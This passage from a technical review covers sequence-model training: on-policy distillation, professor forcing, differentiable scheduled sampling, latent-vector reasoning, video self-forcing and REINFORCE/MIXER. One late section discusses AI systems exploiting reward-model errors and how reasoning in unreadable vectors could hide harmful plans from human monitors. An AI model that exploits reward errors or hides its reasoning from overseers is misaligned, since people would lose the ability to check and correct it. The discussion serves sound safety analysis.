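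Gu and colleagues therefore divided the sum of later mismatches by the number of remaining tokens. In a 500-token response, this reduces the weight of later mismatches in the first token's update about 500-fold. They also drew each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, so the prefixes do not come purely from the student. MiniLLM's updates still account for how each sampled token affects later mismatches, but they only approximate the full gradient.

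Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) changes one line of an existing reinforcement-learning program so that each token's reward is the negative of the mismatch between student and teacher. But it sets the discount factor to zero, so the student optimises only the immediate next token. The company acknowledges that a higher discount factor would be "more mathematically correct" but says that it didn't improve performance in practice.

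The per-token version can still teach a student to avoid bad lines of reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began this mistaken approach received a heavy penalty because the teacher found them unlikely. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text. The student learns to avoid the mistake from the penalty on the tokens that began it, without needing a signal from later losses.

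### Noise and credit for the future

Fu and colleagues report that most current language-model pipelines use the per-token version, mainly because it is less noisy. In the full version, a random event late in a response changes the weight on every earlier token. Under standard assumptions, their upper limit on the gradient's variance grows as T² for the per-token version and T⁴ for the full one, where T is the response length. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises these limits 100-fold and 10,000-fold. These are worst cases, but in a small simulation a higher discount factor also made the gradients noisier and training less stable. The per-token version can also train on unfinished responses.

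Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GR-OPD*, challenge this preference. They give every token in a response the same credit, a weighted average of the teacher's scores across the response. In all five teacher–student pairings, training directly on this average made responses grow towards the length limit and accuracy fall. They then compared each response with others to the same prompt and removed part of the score that the group had in common. With this change, the method beat per-token distillation on mathematics in all five pairings, by up to 11.5 percentage points. Some of that advantage came from stability, because per-token training collapsed where teacher and student reasoned in different styles.

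Foresight in *GR-OPD* is limited because its weights shrink by 1% per token from the start of the response. In a long answer, the first 300 tokens carry about 95% of the total weight. An early token gets credit for the next few hundred tokens, but a token at position 1,000 gets almost none for what follows it.

Tang and Munos found that the full gradient reduced the sequence-level divergence faster. This is consistent with the refusal experiment, because a student can get closer to its teacher by this measure while becoming less useful. Future credit helps when the student and teacher tend to agree on good responses. Mathematics may suit it. *GR-OPD* cites evidence that the teacher gives correct answers a higher average score than incorrect ones about three times in four. In the safety experiment, however, the student and teacher agreed most on refusals.

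### Forward and reverse divergence at each prefix

Developers also choose between reverse KL and forward KL at each prefix. Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL. The per-token version of training is myopic with either choice, because neither gives a token credit for what follows.

The choice between forward and reverse KL affects what the student can learn. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. With forward KL, the gradient on that token's score is the difference between the probabilities, 0.899. With reverse KL, the gradient is multiplied by the student's probability, so it is only about 0.009. Strauss and colleagues saw this effect when they distilled knowledge of programming libraries released after the student model. Reverse KL transferred it poorly, while forward KL and an equal mixture of the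 two succeeded. When the student was already fairly competent, reverse KL did as well or better.

Reverse KL also explains most of the loss of variety that people associate with on-policy distillation. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied the divergence and the source of the training text separately. Reverse KL made the student's outputs less varied with either source. Training on the student's own text made them more varied, but this effect was only a third to a half as large.

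### Gains over distillation on fixed text

Agarwal and colleagues distilled a 3-billion-parameter model into students of 77 to 800 million parameters. On summarisation, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did. The ratio was 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic problems.

For larger models, the best-known result comes from the developers of Qwen3. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces their figures for an 8-billion-parameter student on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems:

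| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed text | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The last row does not include the cost of creating the teacher, so the saving applies only when a strong teacher already exists.

In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a student that scored 60% after training on 400,000 fixed examples reached 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more fixed examples would have taken 9 times as much compute, or 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them first. The estimate is uncertain because it extends a trend to two million examples, and no student was trained on that many.

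On-policy distillation has since become common in released models. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models trained with it, and *GR-OPD* adds DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.

None of these results shows that the improvement came from reducing exposure bias. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*. They compressed models by storing most weights in fewer than three bits, then repaired them with teacher-forced distillation. The repaired Qwen3 models kept 86% of the original performance on questions that required no generated text. They kept 56% on school mathematics, with answers of about 130 tokens, and 27% on the harder MATH-500 problems, with answers of about 410 tokens. The tasks with longer answers were also more difficult, so length alone may not explain the decline.

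After teacher-forced distillation, 70% of one model's MATH-500 answers ended in repetition, compared with 12% for the original model. An on-policy stage cut this to 17%. Across four models and two levels of compression, the on-policy stage raised the share of original performance retained on MATH-500 from 35% to 70%. Continuing the teacher-forced training for the same number of steps helped much less. But the on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers, so the gains can't all be attributed to distillation, and the reward could have acted through the model's outputs.

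Distillation may not always need on-policy text. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) trained students on fixed teacher text with a mixture of two targets, the teacher's full distribution and the single token it had written. They measured exposure bias as the student's divergence from the teacher on student-written prefixes minus its divergence on teacher-written ones. The mixture made the student fit the teacher's text slightly worse, but the reduction in exposure bias more than compensated. Adaptive versions of the method beat on-policy methods on reasoning and coding tests with about a tenth of the training compute.

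Their explanation is that some tokens, such as a plus sign in a calculation, have to be exactly right, while others can vary. Training on the single token concentrates probability where precision matters, and training on the full distribution preserves variety elsewhere. The result suggests that a developer should try a well-tuned teacher-forced baseline before spending compute on generation.

### When the teacher reads poor text

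On-policy distillation removes the student's mismatch between training and use, but it gives the teacher a similar one, because the teacher must now make predictions on prefixes it would rarely have produced. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They found that the gap between the teacher's predictions on student text and those on its own text grew as responses got longer.

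*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how well a 4-billion-parameter teacher could finish answers that a 0.6-billion-parameter student had begun. The longer the student's part, the closer the teacher's accuracy fell to the student's own. Training on only the first 30% of each response worked about as well as training on all of it, whereas training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. Giving less weight to tokens that came after large disagreements between teacher and student raised one student's AIME 2025 score by 6.9 points early in training, but by only 1.7 points at the end.

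The teacher can also assign high probability to bad text. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop while the teacher gives each repeated token a high probability, because repeated text usually keeps repeating. A low reverse KL always means that the student's behaviour is likely under the teacher, which is why Thinking Machines Lab calls it "unhackable", but that behaviour can still be a loop. The full version of reverse KL can reward the student for entering the loop. The per-token version does not, but it does little to train the student to leave.

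A third problem comes from scoring only the sampled token. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is about −11.5, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) switches to forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens where the two models disagree strongly. It also has the student continue from openings the teacher wrote. The method scored 3.3 points higher than plain on-policy distillation on mathematics and 6.2 points higher on science questions.

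Distillation can also fail because the two models split the same text into different tokens. The teacher then penalises the student for token splits that the teacher would never produce. Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student whose average score on five mathematics tests was initially 28.2. Plain on-policy distillation raised it to 36.4. Ignoring the mismatched special tokens raised it to 40.7, and comparing the models over the teacher's most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one gave 41.7. The teacher scored 56.0, so just over half of the original gap remained.

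### Distilling a model into itself

The teacher can be another version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data, which taught it about the company but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised that score to 83%, and the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. In another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on its own samples made it worse at following instructions. A possible reason is that each small batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution, so the model drifts away from the text it is training on. Distillation from a fixed teacher continually corrects this drift.

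A model can also act as its own teacher if the teacher copy sees the solution to a problem while the student copy sees only the question. The results have been poor for models that reason at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on competition mathematics and found that accuracy fell by up to 17% relative to the starting point. Self-distillation worked better for changing style. In an experiment by LMSYS (2026), a Qwen3.5 model learned to reason more briefly without any task reward and kept its performance.

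As with DAgger, a student can copy far-sighted behaviour from its teacher even if its own training ignores the later consequences of its choices. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then distilled the result back into the original base model with a discount factor of zero. The student matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. If reinforcement learning had taught the teacher to steer its later inputs, the student could have copied that too.

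## Backpropagating through generated outputs

Per-token distillation trains a student on text it wrote itself, but it doesn't credit a token for its effect on later ones. Backpropagation could supply that credit if gradients could flow from a later loss back through an earlier output, but they can't flow through a word because choosing one is a discrete step. Some researchers leave the words fixed and correct the hidden states around them. Others feed back a blend of words instead of a single one, or work with outputs that are already continuous, such as video frames.

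### Why a sampled token blocks the gradient

To sample a token, software can divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, and pick a random point on the line. Suppose the segment for "cat" runs from 0.30 to 0.38 and the point falls at 0.35. A small change in the probabilities moves the ends of the segment slightly, but "cat" is still the next input, so the input causes no change in later losses. If an end moves past 0.35, a different token becomes the input, and the derivative does not exist where the end crosses that point.

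Averaged over all random points, the later loss changes smoothly, because moving an edge changes how often each word comes up. But all of that change comes from the jumps, and backpropagation computes only the slope between them, which is zero. Greedy decoding has the same problem, since the chosen word changes only where two words tie for the highest score.

### Professor forcing

Professor forcing leaves the sampled words alone and tries to make the network behave the same way whoever wrote the prefix. Lamb and colleagues run the model once on true tokens and once freely, and record its hidden states at every step, sometimes with its next-token probabilities. A second network, the discriminator, reads a record b and estimates D(b), the probability that it came from the teacher-forced run. It reads the record both forwards and backwards, so its judgement of one step can draw on later steps.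 Its own loss is

−log D(b_forced) − log(1 − D(b_free)).

The generator, which is the model that writes the text, has up to three losses:

- NLL, the usual cross-entropy on the data
- C_f = −log D(b_free), which is low when free-running behaviour passes for teacher-forced behaviour
- C_t = −log(1 − D(b_forced)), an optional loss that pulls teacher-forced behaviour towards free-running behaviour.

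Lamb and colleagues use two rules to keep the generator and discriminator in balance. They pass the discriminator's gradients to the generator only when the discriminator's accuracy is above 75%, since a poor discriminator gives misleading gradients. They stop training the discriminator when its accuracy exceeds 99%.

Suppose the free run produces "The cat barked at", and the discriminator flags the hidden state at the fourth step as unusual. The gradient of C_f flows back through that state to the earlier ones, so it adjusts how the network updates its state after reading "cat" and "barked". But it carries no information about what would have followed a word other than "cat". If the record includes the next-token probabilities, the gradient can adjust those directly, but it still only reflects how the record would change if the probabilities were different and the words stayed the same.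 Professor forcing therefore also backpropagates through the hidden states on self-generated text, but not through the choice of words.

Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling does not apply here. If a model matches the data's distribution exactly, the two kinds of record are statistically the same, so no discriminator can beat chance. The cross-entropy is also at its minimum.

When a model's outputs are continuous, gradients may be able to pass through them. Lamb and colleagues also trained a handwriting model, which produces pen coordinates. Software can draw a coordinate from a bell curve as μ + σ × noise, where the model supplies the centre μ and the width σ. Once the noise is fixed, the coordinate depends smoothly on μ and σ, so a gradient from a later hidden state can pass through the coordinate to the step that produced it, unless the code contains a stop-gradient. Lamb and colleagues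 do not say whether theirs does. The decision to lift the pen is a yes-or-no draw, so no gradient passes through it either way. Their audio model sorted the signal into 8,000 discrete levels, which also blocks the gradient.

The measured gains were uneven. On character-level text, the validation loss fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, but training took about three times as long. There was no gain on word-level text, or on audio when the training sequences were shorter than 100 steps. On longer audio, the average distance between teacher-forced and free-running hidden states fell from 22.8 to 16.4. This confirms that the method brings the hidden states closer together, as it is trained to do, but closer hidden states don't necessarily mean better output.

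Human ratings are more direct evidence. Volunteers preferred the professor-forced handwriting in 77% of 768 comparisons. Listeners rated professor-forced synthetic chanting 2.20 on average on a scale from 1 to 3, against 1.30 for teacher forcing. In the handwriting test, however, the teacher-forced model had trained on 50-step sequences but had to generate 1,000 steps, while the professor-forced model had already generated 1,000 steps at a time during training. This was possible because the discriminator classifies behaviour in 50-step segments and needs no targets for the extra steps. Scheduled sampling could not have done the same because it needs a target at every step.

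### Feeding back a blend of words

The end-to-end baseline of Ranzato and colleagues avoids the draw altogether. It takes the k most probable words, rescales their probabilities v₁ to vₖ so that they sum to one, and feeds back

v₁ e(w₁) + v₂ e(w₂) + … + vₖ e(wₖ),

where e(w) is the embedding of word w, the vector that represents it at the model's input. If "cat" has probability 0.08, "dog" has 0.05 and k is 2, the next input is about 62% "cat" and 38% "dog". Ordinary backpropagation can pass through this input. As in scheduled sampling, training starts with true words and gradually brings in the blends.

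| Task and measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Blended inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 |
| Translation, BLEU-4 | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 |
| Image captioning, BLEU-4 | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 |

Backpropagating through generated outputs did not help in this comparison. Scheduled sampling, which passes no gradient through the outputs, did better on two of the three tasks. MIXER, which trains on a reward for the finished text, beat the other three methods on every task.

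Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, had more success with a similar idea. Suppose the reference translation is "The cat purrs" and the model has written "The dog". Scheduled sampling would now raise the probability of "purrs" after "dog". The better correction is to make "cat" more likely at the second step, which requires a gradient from the third step back to the second. Their version feeds back

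Σ_y e(y) × exp(α s(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(α s(y′)),

where s(y) is the model's score for word y before conversion to a probability. At α = 1, this is an average of all the embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. As α grows, it approaches the embedding of the top word alone. To imitate random sampling instead of greedy choice, they first add noise of the form −ln(−ln U) to each score, with U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing the word with the highest noisy score is equivalent to drawing from the model's probabilities, and the formula softens that choice as well.

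No value of α is ideal. Suppose only two words matter. Gradients through the blend are then proportional to how fast the leading word's weight changes as its score rises.

| α | Weight on the leader, ahead by 1 | Sensitivity | Weight on the leader, ahead by 0.1 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.73 | 2.0 |

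With a high α, the input is close to a real word, but the gradient almost vanishes unless the two scores are nearly tied. With a low α, the gradient is useful everywhere and the input resembles no word. Goyal and colleagues tried both a fixed α and one that changed over the course of training. These are their test scores for labelling names in German text (F1) and for German–English translation (BLEU):

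| Training | Names | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 53.32 | 19.11 |
| Scheduled sampling, top word | 54.83 | 19.85 |
| Blend around the top word, fixed α | 55.88 | 20.28 |
| Blend around the top word, changing α | 56.33 | 20.18 |
| Scheduled sampling, random draw | 54.60 | 19.69 |
| Blend around a random draw, fixed α | 56.25 | 19.69 |
| Blend around a random draw, changing α | 54.20 | 20.60 |

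Blending beat the corresponding form of scheduled sampling in six of eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. It took about as long to train. The models were small, and each score comes from whichever of several runs did best on validation data, so differences of half a point may not mean much. The earlier baseline's cut-off at k words may explain part of the contrast with it. When one word displaces another from the top k, the input jumps, so the baseline's objective was not fully continuous.

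The gradients are exact for a model that takes blends as input but biased for one that takes single words. In use, a language model never receives 62% "cat" and 38% "dog", so training on blends replaces one mismatch between training and use with another. In the earlier two-token example, a model that always fed back its full mixture would give the second step the same input every time, 0.6 e(*a*) + 0.4 e(*b*). The best prediction from that input gives *c* a probability of 0.6. Training would not determine what the model predicts after a plain *a* or a plain *b*, which are the only inputs it gets in use. This may be why translation training became unstable when Goyal and colleagues never mixed in true words, though they attribute this to the size of the search space, and name labelling, with only ten possible outputs, still worked.

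A model could also hide information in the weights of a blend, and training on later losses rewards it for doing so. Similarly, in Oesterheld's Fibonacci example, a predictor that received credit for later accuracy could hide a useful number in the decimals of its answer. The model can no longer use the weights this way once the software feeds back a single word at each step instead of a blend.

Blending lets gradients from later losses flow back through the model's earlier outputs, but the targets are still the words of the reference, whatever the model writes. An earlier output can therefore lower later losses only by making those words easier to predict, so the model is not rewarded for steering towards easy text.

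### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Backpropagation needs no approximation if a model feeds back continuous vectors when it is used as well as when it is trained. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) applied this to the reasoning a model does before it answers. Their method, Coconut, uses the model's last hidden state directly as the next input instead of first turning it into a word.

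Nobody knows what these vectors should contain, so Coconut starts from worked solutions in words and removes the words in stages. Suppose a solution to problem x has steps s₁ to s_M. At stage k, vectors replace the first k steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss for that stage as

−log p(sₖ₊₁, …, s_M | hₖ, x),

where hₖ is the latest vector. The vectors have no loss of their own. Each learns only from its effect on the words that follow, and nothing requires it to encode the step it replaced. Teacher forcing gives each word a loss of its own and no credit for its effect on later inputs, so the vectors learn in the opposite way.

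The vectors don't have the usual kind of exposure bias, because the model trains on vectors it produced itself. The remaining words still come from the data, so training doesn't account for the consequences of the visible text, just as under teacher forcing. Training is also slower, because each vector depends on the one before it, so n vectors require n + 1 sequential passes through the model.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2 on logic puzzles that require finding a path through a graph. A model trained to reason in words often invented links or arrived at the wrong destination. Coconut became more accurate as it used more vectors. Hao and colleagues probed the vectors and concluded that one vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to commit early to a single path. Such a vector resembles a blend of words, but Coconut receives the same kind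 of input in training and in use.

Later work has extended the idea. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) applies the same staged training to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with one pass through the data per stage instead of five. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (Jiang, 2026) uses a small network to produce all the reasoning vectors in a single pass, which removes the long chain of steps. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, 2026) trains a reward model to score the vectors themselves.

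### Video models trained on their own frames

The most detailed comparisons of how much gradient to pass back through generated outputs come from video. An autoregressive video model generates a short chunk of frames at a time, starting each chunk as noise and removing the noise over several steps. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) describes teacher forcing, with real earlier chunks as context, as the standard training stage for such models. Self Forcing (2025) then trains the model on chunks it generated itself. It uses a larger teacher model, which processes the whole video at once, to determine how each chunk should change to look more realistic.

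The frames are continuous, so an exact gradient path exists from a late chunk to an early one. It runs through a cache of keys and values, the vectors that attention reads, which the model stores for each finished chunk and uses to generate later ones. Self Forcing cuts this path to save memory. *Solaris* (2026) reports that the original code stops removing noise at a randomly chosen step, backpropagates through that step only, and puts a stop-gradient on the cached keys and values. Because the teacher evaluates the chunks together, training can still adjust an early chunk to fit the later chunks as they turned out, but the gradient doesn't account for how the early chunk influenced them.

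Two successors restore parts of the path:

| Training | What the loss on a later chunk can train |
|---|---|
| Self Forcing | How the model reads its memory |
| Self Gradient Forcing | Also how it stores earlier chunks in memory |
| Connected Self Forcing | Also how it generated earlier chunks that it reads directly |
| Full backpropagation | All of these, including effects passed on through the chunks in between |

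Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Self Forcing*, write the training signal for chunk j as

gⱼ + λ Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ⱼ₎ (∂xᵢ/∂xⱼ)ᵀ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the teacher's direct signal for chunk i, and ∂xᵢ/∂xⱼ measures how a change in chunk j would change chunk i. The sum is the output route, and setting λ to zero removes it. To save memory, the method first generates the whole video, keeping only enough information to repeat each calculation. It then works backwards from the last chunk, regenerating one chunk at a time. The gradient passes from each regenerated chunk into the stored memory and from there to the chunk that produced it, but no further, so the method computes only part of the full derivative.

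Zhang and colleagues measured the cost on eight GPUs, for models that generate three frames at a time and for models that generate one. Memory is the highest figure for any one GPU, and time is relative to Self Forcing:

| Training | Peak memory, three frames | Time | Peak memory, one frame | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 104 GiB | 1.00 | 184 GiB | 1.00 |
| Full backpropagation | 149 GiB | 1.15 | Ran out | – |
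| Connected Self Forcing | 88 GiB | 1.27 | 88 GiB | 1.41 |

The frames here are compressed, and each stands for several frames of the finished video. Connected Self Forcing used the least memory because it discards each chunk's calculation as soon as it has the gradient, not because it adds credit assignment. *Self Gradient Forcing* similarly reports that its method raised peak memory from 79 to 87 GB and training time by 13%, while training ran out of GPU memory when the whole stored memory was kept differentiable.

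Backpropagating further through generated outputs clearly helped in a toy experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to continue a series of numbers for 20 steps and tested them on up to 124 steps. Beyond step 20, the average squared error was 0.0309 with Self Forcing, 0.0271 with their method and 0.0263 with full backpropagation. The inputs fully determined the right continuation, so the networks had a single correct path to return to.

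The pattern was less regular on real video. For four-minute videos from models that started from teacher forcing, Connected Self Forcing averaged 0.870 across six quality and consistency scores, compared with 0.855 for Self Forcing and 0.850 for Self Gradient Forcing. In a one-minute test with a different starting model, full backpropagation scored 0.853, slightly below Self Forcing at 0.854 and Connected Self Forcing at 0.859. Zhang and colleagues suggest that full backpropagation may give early chunks too much feedback from later chunks relative to the direct signal. They trained each version only once, so chance could also explain differences this small.

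Credit for later effects may also have made some videos more static. With the teacher-forced start, the motion score for one-minute videos fell from 0.70 under Self Forcing to 0.50 under Connected Self Forcing. A possible explanation is that less can go wrong later in a scene where little happens, much as a short refusal left the distilled student little room to differ from its teacher. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the later feedback that opposed the direct signal, motion increased and average quality fell slightly, which fits this explanation. Other results don't fit it. With the start used in the one-minute comparison above, the motion score was 0.44 with no later feedback, 0.85 at half strength and 0.60 at full strength. The score is also unreliable, since *Self Gradient Forcing* found that scene jumps and distorted objects can inflate it.

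Training on generated frames does not fix every fault. *Trajectory Forcing* notes that colour shifts and blurring persist even without a mismatch between training and use, so these faults must also have another cause.

### How far ahead truncated gradients reach

Cutting the backward pass is an old technique called truncated backpropagation. The software keeps the calculations of the last k steps and treats everything before them as constant, so an output gets credit only for its effects up to k steps later. If the software splits a 1,000-step sequence into segments of 50, the first output in a segment gets credit for its effects on the 49 steps after it, and the last output gets no credit for its effects on later steps.

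Without truncation, the software has to store the calculations for the whole sequence, so memory use grows with the sequence's length. Long chains also make gradients unstable, because each step multiplies the gradient by another factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 at each step shrinks the gradient to about 0.003% of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold. Connected Self Forcing reduces this problem by letting gradients travel from a late chunk to the memory of an early one without passing through the chunks between them.

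The same choice arises when models reason in internal vectors, which is commonly called latent reasoning or "neuralese". The forum post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes a model by Geiping and colleagues that repeats a block of layers many times. Training backpropagates through only the last k repetitions, however many the model performs.

*The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of memory in video models, notes that truncation limits how far supervision reaches even when a model trains entirely on its own output. Training can therefore be fully on-policy and still assign no credit for effects more than a few steps ahead.

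The length of the backward pass does not limit how long the learned behaviour remains useful, because the same parameters operate at every step. *Self Gradient Forcing* trained its model only on five-second windows, yet human raters preferred its four-minute videos to those from Self Forcing by 34 to 49 percentage points, depending on the setup. The model had learned to store frames in a way that helped a few seconds later, and the same storage method also helped minutes later.

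### Whether such gradients help alignment

In 2026, contributors to the LessWrong forum disagreed about whether reasoning in vectors would make AI systems easier to align. Supporters argued that it would help with tasks that a computer cannot grade exactly, such as writing a joke. To train reasoning in words for such tasks, developers often build a reward model from human ratings, and the system can learn to exploit its errors. If the reasoning consists of vectors, developers can instead collect good answers and backpropagate the ordinary cross-entropy loss through the reasoning. This method needs no reward model, so the system has no such errors to exploit.

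That benefit is real, but it comes from the fixed answers rather than the vectors. As one critic pointed out, developers can also train reasoning in words towards the same goal without a reward model, by using a policy gradient with the log-probability of the known answer as the reward. The remaining advantage of vectors is practical, because developers who train reasoning in words may fall back on reward models if the policy gradient is too noisy or needs too much compute. Vectors don't guarantee that developers will avoid reward models either, since Du uses one to judge latent reasoning.

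Fixed answers also work badly for tasks with many good answers. Suppose 1,000 story ideas would be equally good and the dataset contains one of them. A model that settles on a single idea in its reasoning and improves it will match the dataset about once in 1,000 attempts. The loss penalises it the rest of the time, which discourages it from committing to one idea, as good writing requires. Scheduled sampling has the same weakness, because the target is still the original next word even after the model has written something else.

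The main argument against reasoning in vectors is that people can read reasoning in words and may notice a harmful plan. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* replies that the words may drift from their ordinary meaning, and that one vector holding a whole thought could be easier to decode than many such words. This depends on interpretability tools good enough to decode the vectors. *Gradient updates for alignment may not map onto model's reasoning* objects instead that corrections based on human feedback will no longer act cleanly on reasoning in a private code. The gradient reaches the vectors and is exact, so the doubt is about what the model learns from it. Feedback on answers alone can also go wrong when a model reasons in words, but people can then check the reasoning as well as the answer.

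*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* had noted that early designs had unimpressive scores and that nobody had scaled them up. The dispute became more pressing in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique "recurrent depth". The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

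On current evidence, the loss of readable reasoning is more certain than the proposed benefit, which is also limited to reasoning that ends in an answer. An agent that runs programs or talks to people makes discrete choices that change things outside the network, where backpropagation doesn't work. Training it on the results of those choices requires a method that needs only a reward.

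## Sequence-level reinforcement learning

In sequence-level reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole sequence, a program or a person gives it a reward, and training makes the choices in well-rewarded sequences more likely. An early token can gain probability because of what came after it. Training needs no gradient through the text because the reward comes from outside the model. In 2015, researchers used this method to tune small translation and captioning models. It is now a standard stage in training large language models, and some researchers have begun to use it in pretraining.

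### REINFORCE with a baseline

Let R(y) be the reward for a finished text y. Training maximises E[R(y)], the average reward over texts that the model writes. The fixed-sample term of the gradient is zero, because the reward depends on the text and not directly on the model's parameters. Only the sampling term is left:

∇E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) × Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ].

This is REINFORCE. It uses the reward only as a number, so R can be a BLEU score, the result of running a program, or a person's rating.

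The formula also covers agents, whose text alternates with replies from programs or people. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole episode as the product of the model's probabilities for its own choices and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into two sums, one for the model and one for the environment. The environment's sum has a gradient of zero because it does not depend on θ, so the gradient can be computed without knowing how the environment works. Training still credits the model's choices for the replies they led to, because those replies affect the reward.

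A single sample gives a noisy estimate of this gradient. To reduce the noise, one subtracts a baseline bₜ, which may depend on the text before a token but not on the token itself. Since E[∇ log p] is zero, the average gradient stays the same:

∇E[R(y)] = E[ Σₜ (R(y) − bₜ) × ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ].

If the baseline is the expected reward, training makes a token more likely when the text scores better than expected and less likely when it scores worse.

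In the two-token example, *a* always leads to *c*, while *b* leads to *d* or *e*. Suppose that a sequence ending in *c* gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, and that training holds the second-token probabilities fixed. The probability of *a*, q, starts at 0.6, so the expected reward, used as the baseline, is also 0.6. The logit z is the model's raw score for *a* minus its raw score for *b*, and q = 1/(1 + e^−z). The derivative of log q with respect to z is 1 − q, and that of log(1 − q) is −q.

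| Token drawn | How often | Reward minus baseline | Derivative of its log-probability | Gradient on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| *b* | 40% | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.36 |

The average gradient is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Both draws raise z, since *a* is rewarded and *b* is penalised. Without the baseline, the gradient would be 0.4 for *a* and 0 for *b*, so the average would still be 0.24, but the variance would be four times as large. One step of size 1 along the average gradient raises q from 0.60 to about 0.66, and repeated steps take it towards 1.

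At the same point, the teacher-forcing gradient depends only on how often *a* occurs in the data. That is 60% of the time, so the gradient is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. REINFORCE instead depends only on what follows *a*, so it rewards the model for choosing tokens for their later effects, up to the end of the episode, which is the stretch of text or interaction that the reward covers. The model doesn't need to foresee those effects at first, as long as sequences beginning with *a* score better.

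### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time when they started from an untrained model. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, nearly every random sequence scores badly, so the model almost never generates one worth reinforcing. Teacher forcing narrows the search greatly. On one of their datasets, it reduced the model's perplexity from around 10,000 to 50, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly 50 equally likely words at each step.

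MIXER therefore starts from a teacher-forced model and hands over the sentence a few words at a time:

1. Train with cross-entropy alone for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 25 for translation.
2. For the next five epochs, keep the true words and the cross-entropy loss for all but the last two words (three for translation). The model writes those last words itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score of the finished text.
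3. Let the model write two or three more words from the end, train for another five epochs, and repeat until it writes the whole sentence.

For a 15-word caption, this takes about eight rounds. In each round, credit for the finished text reaches further back, and it reaches the choice of the first word only in the last round. The baseline comes from a small linear model that predicts the reward from the hidden state. Ranzato and colleagues prevent this model's prediction errors from training the main network.

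| Task and measure | Teacher forcing | MIXER |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU-4 | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning, BLEU-4 | 27.8 | 29.16 |

These scores are for greedy decoding. On two of the three tasks, the other methods could not match them even with beam search. But MIXER makes two changes at once, training the model on its own words and optimising the measure used in the test. Scheduled sampling makes only the first change, and it gained 2.4 points on translation, compared with MIXER's 3.0. On summarisation it lost 0.8 points while MIXER gained 3.2, so the reward probably made most of the difference there.

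Ranzato and colleagues found that REINFORCE failed when started from random initialization. They also tried the combined loss without the gradual handover, and the model still did not get beyond chance.

### Whether the reward explains the gains

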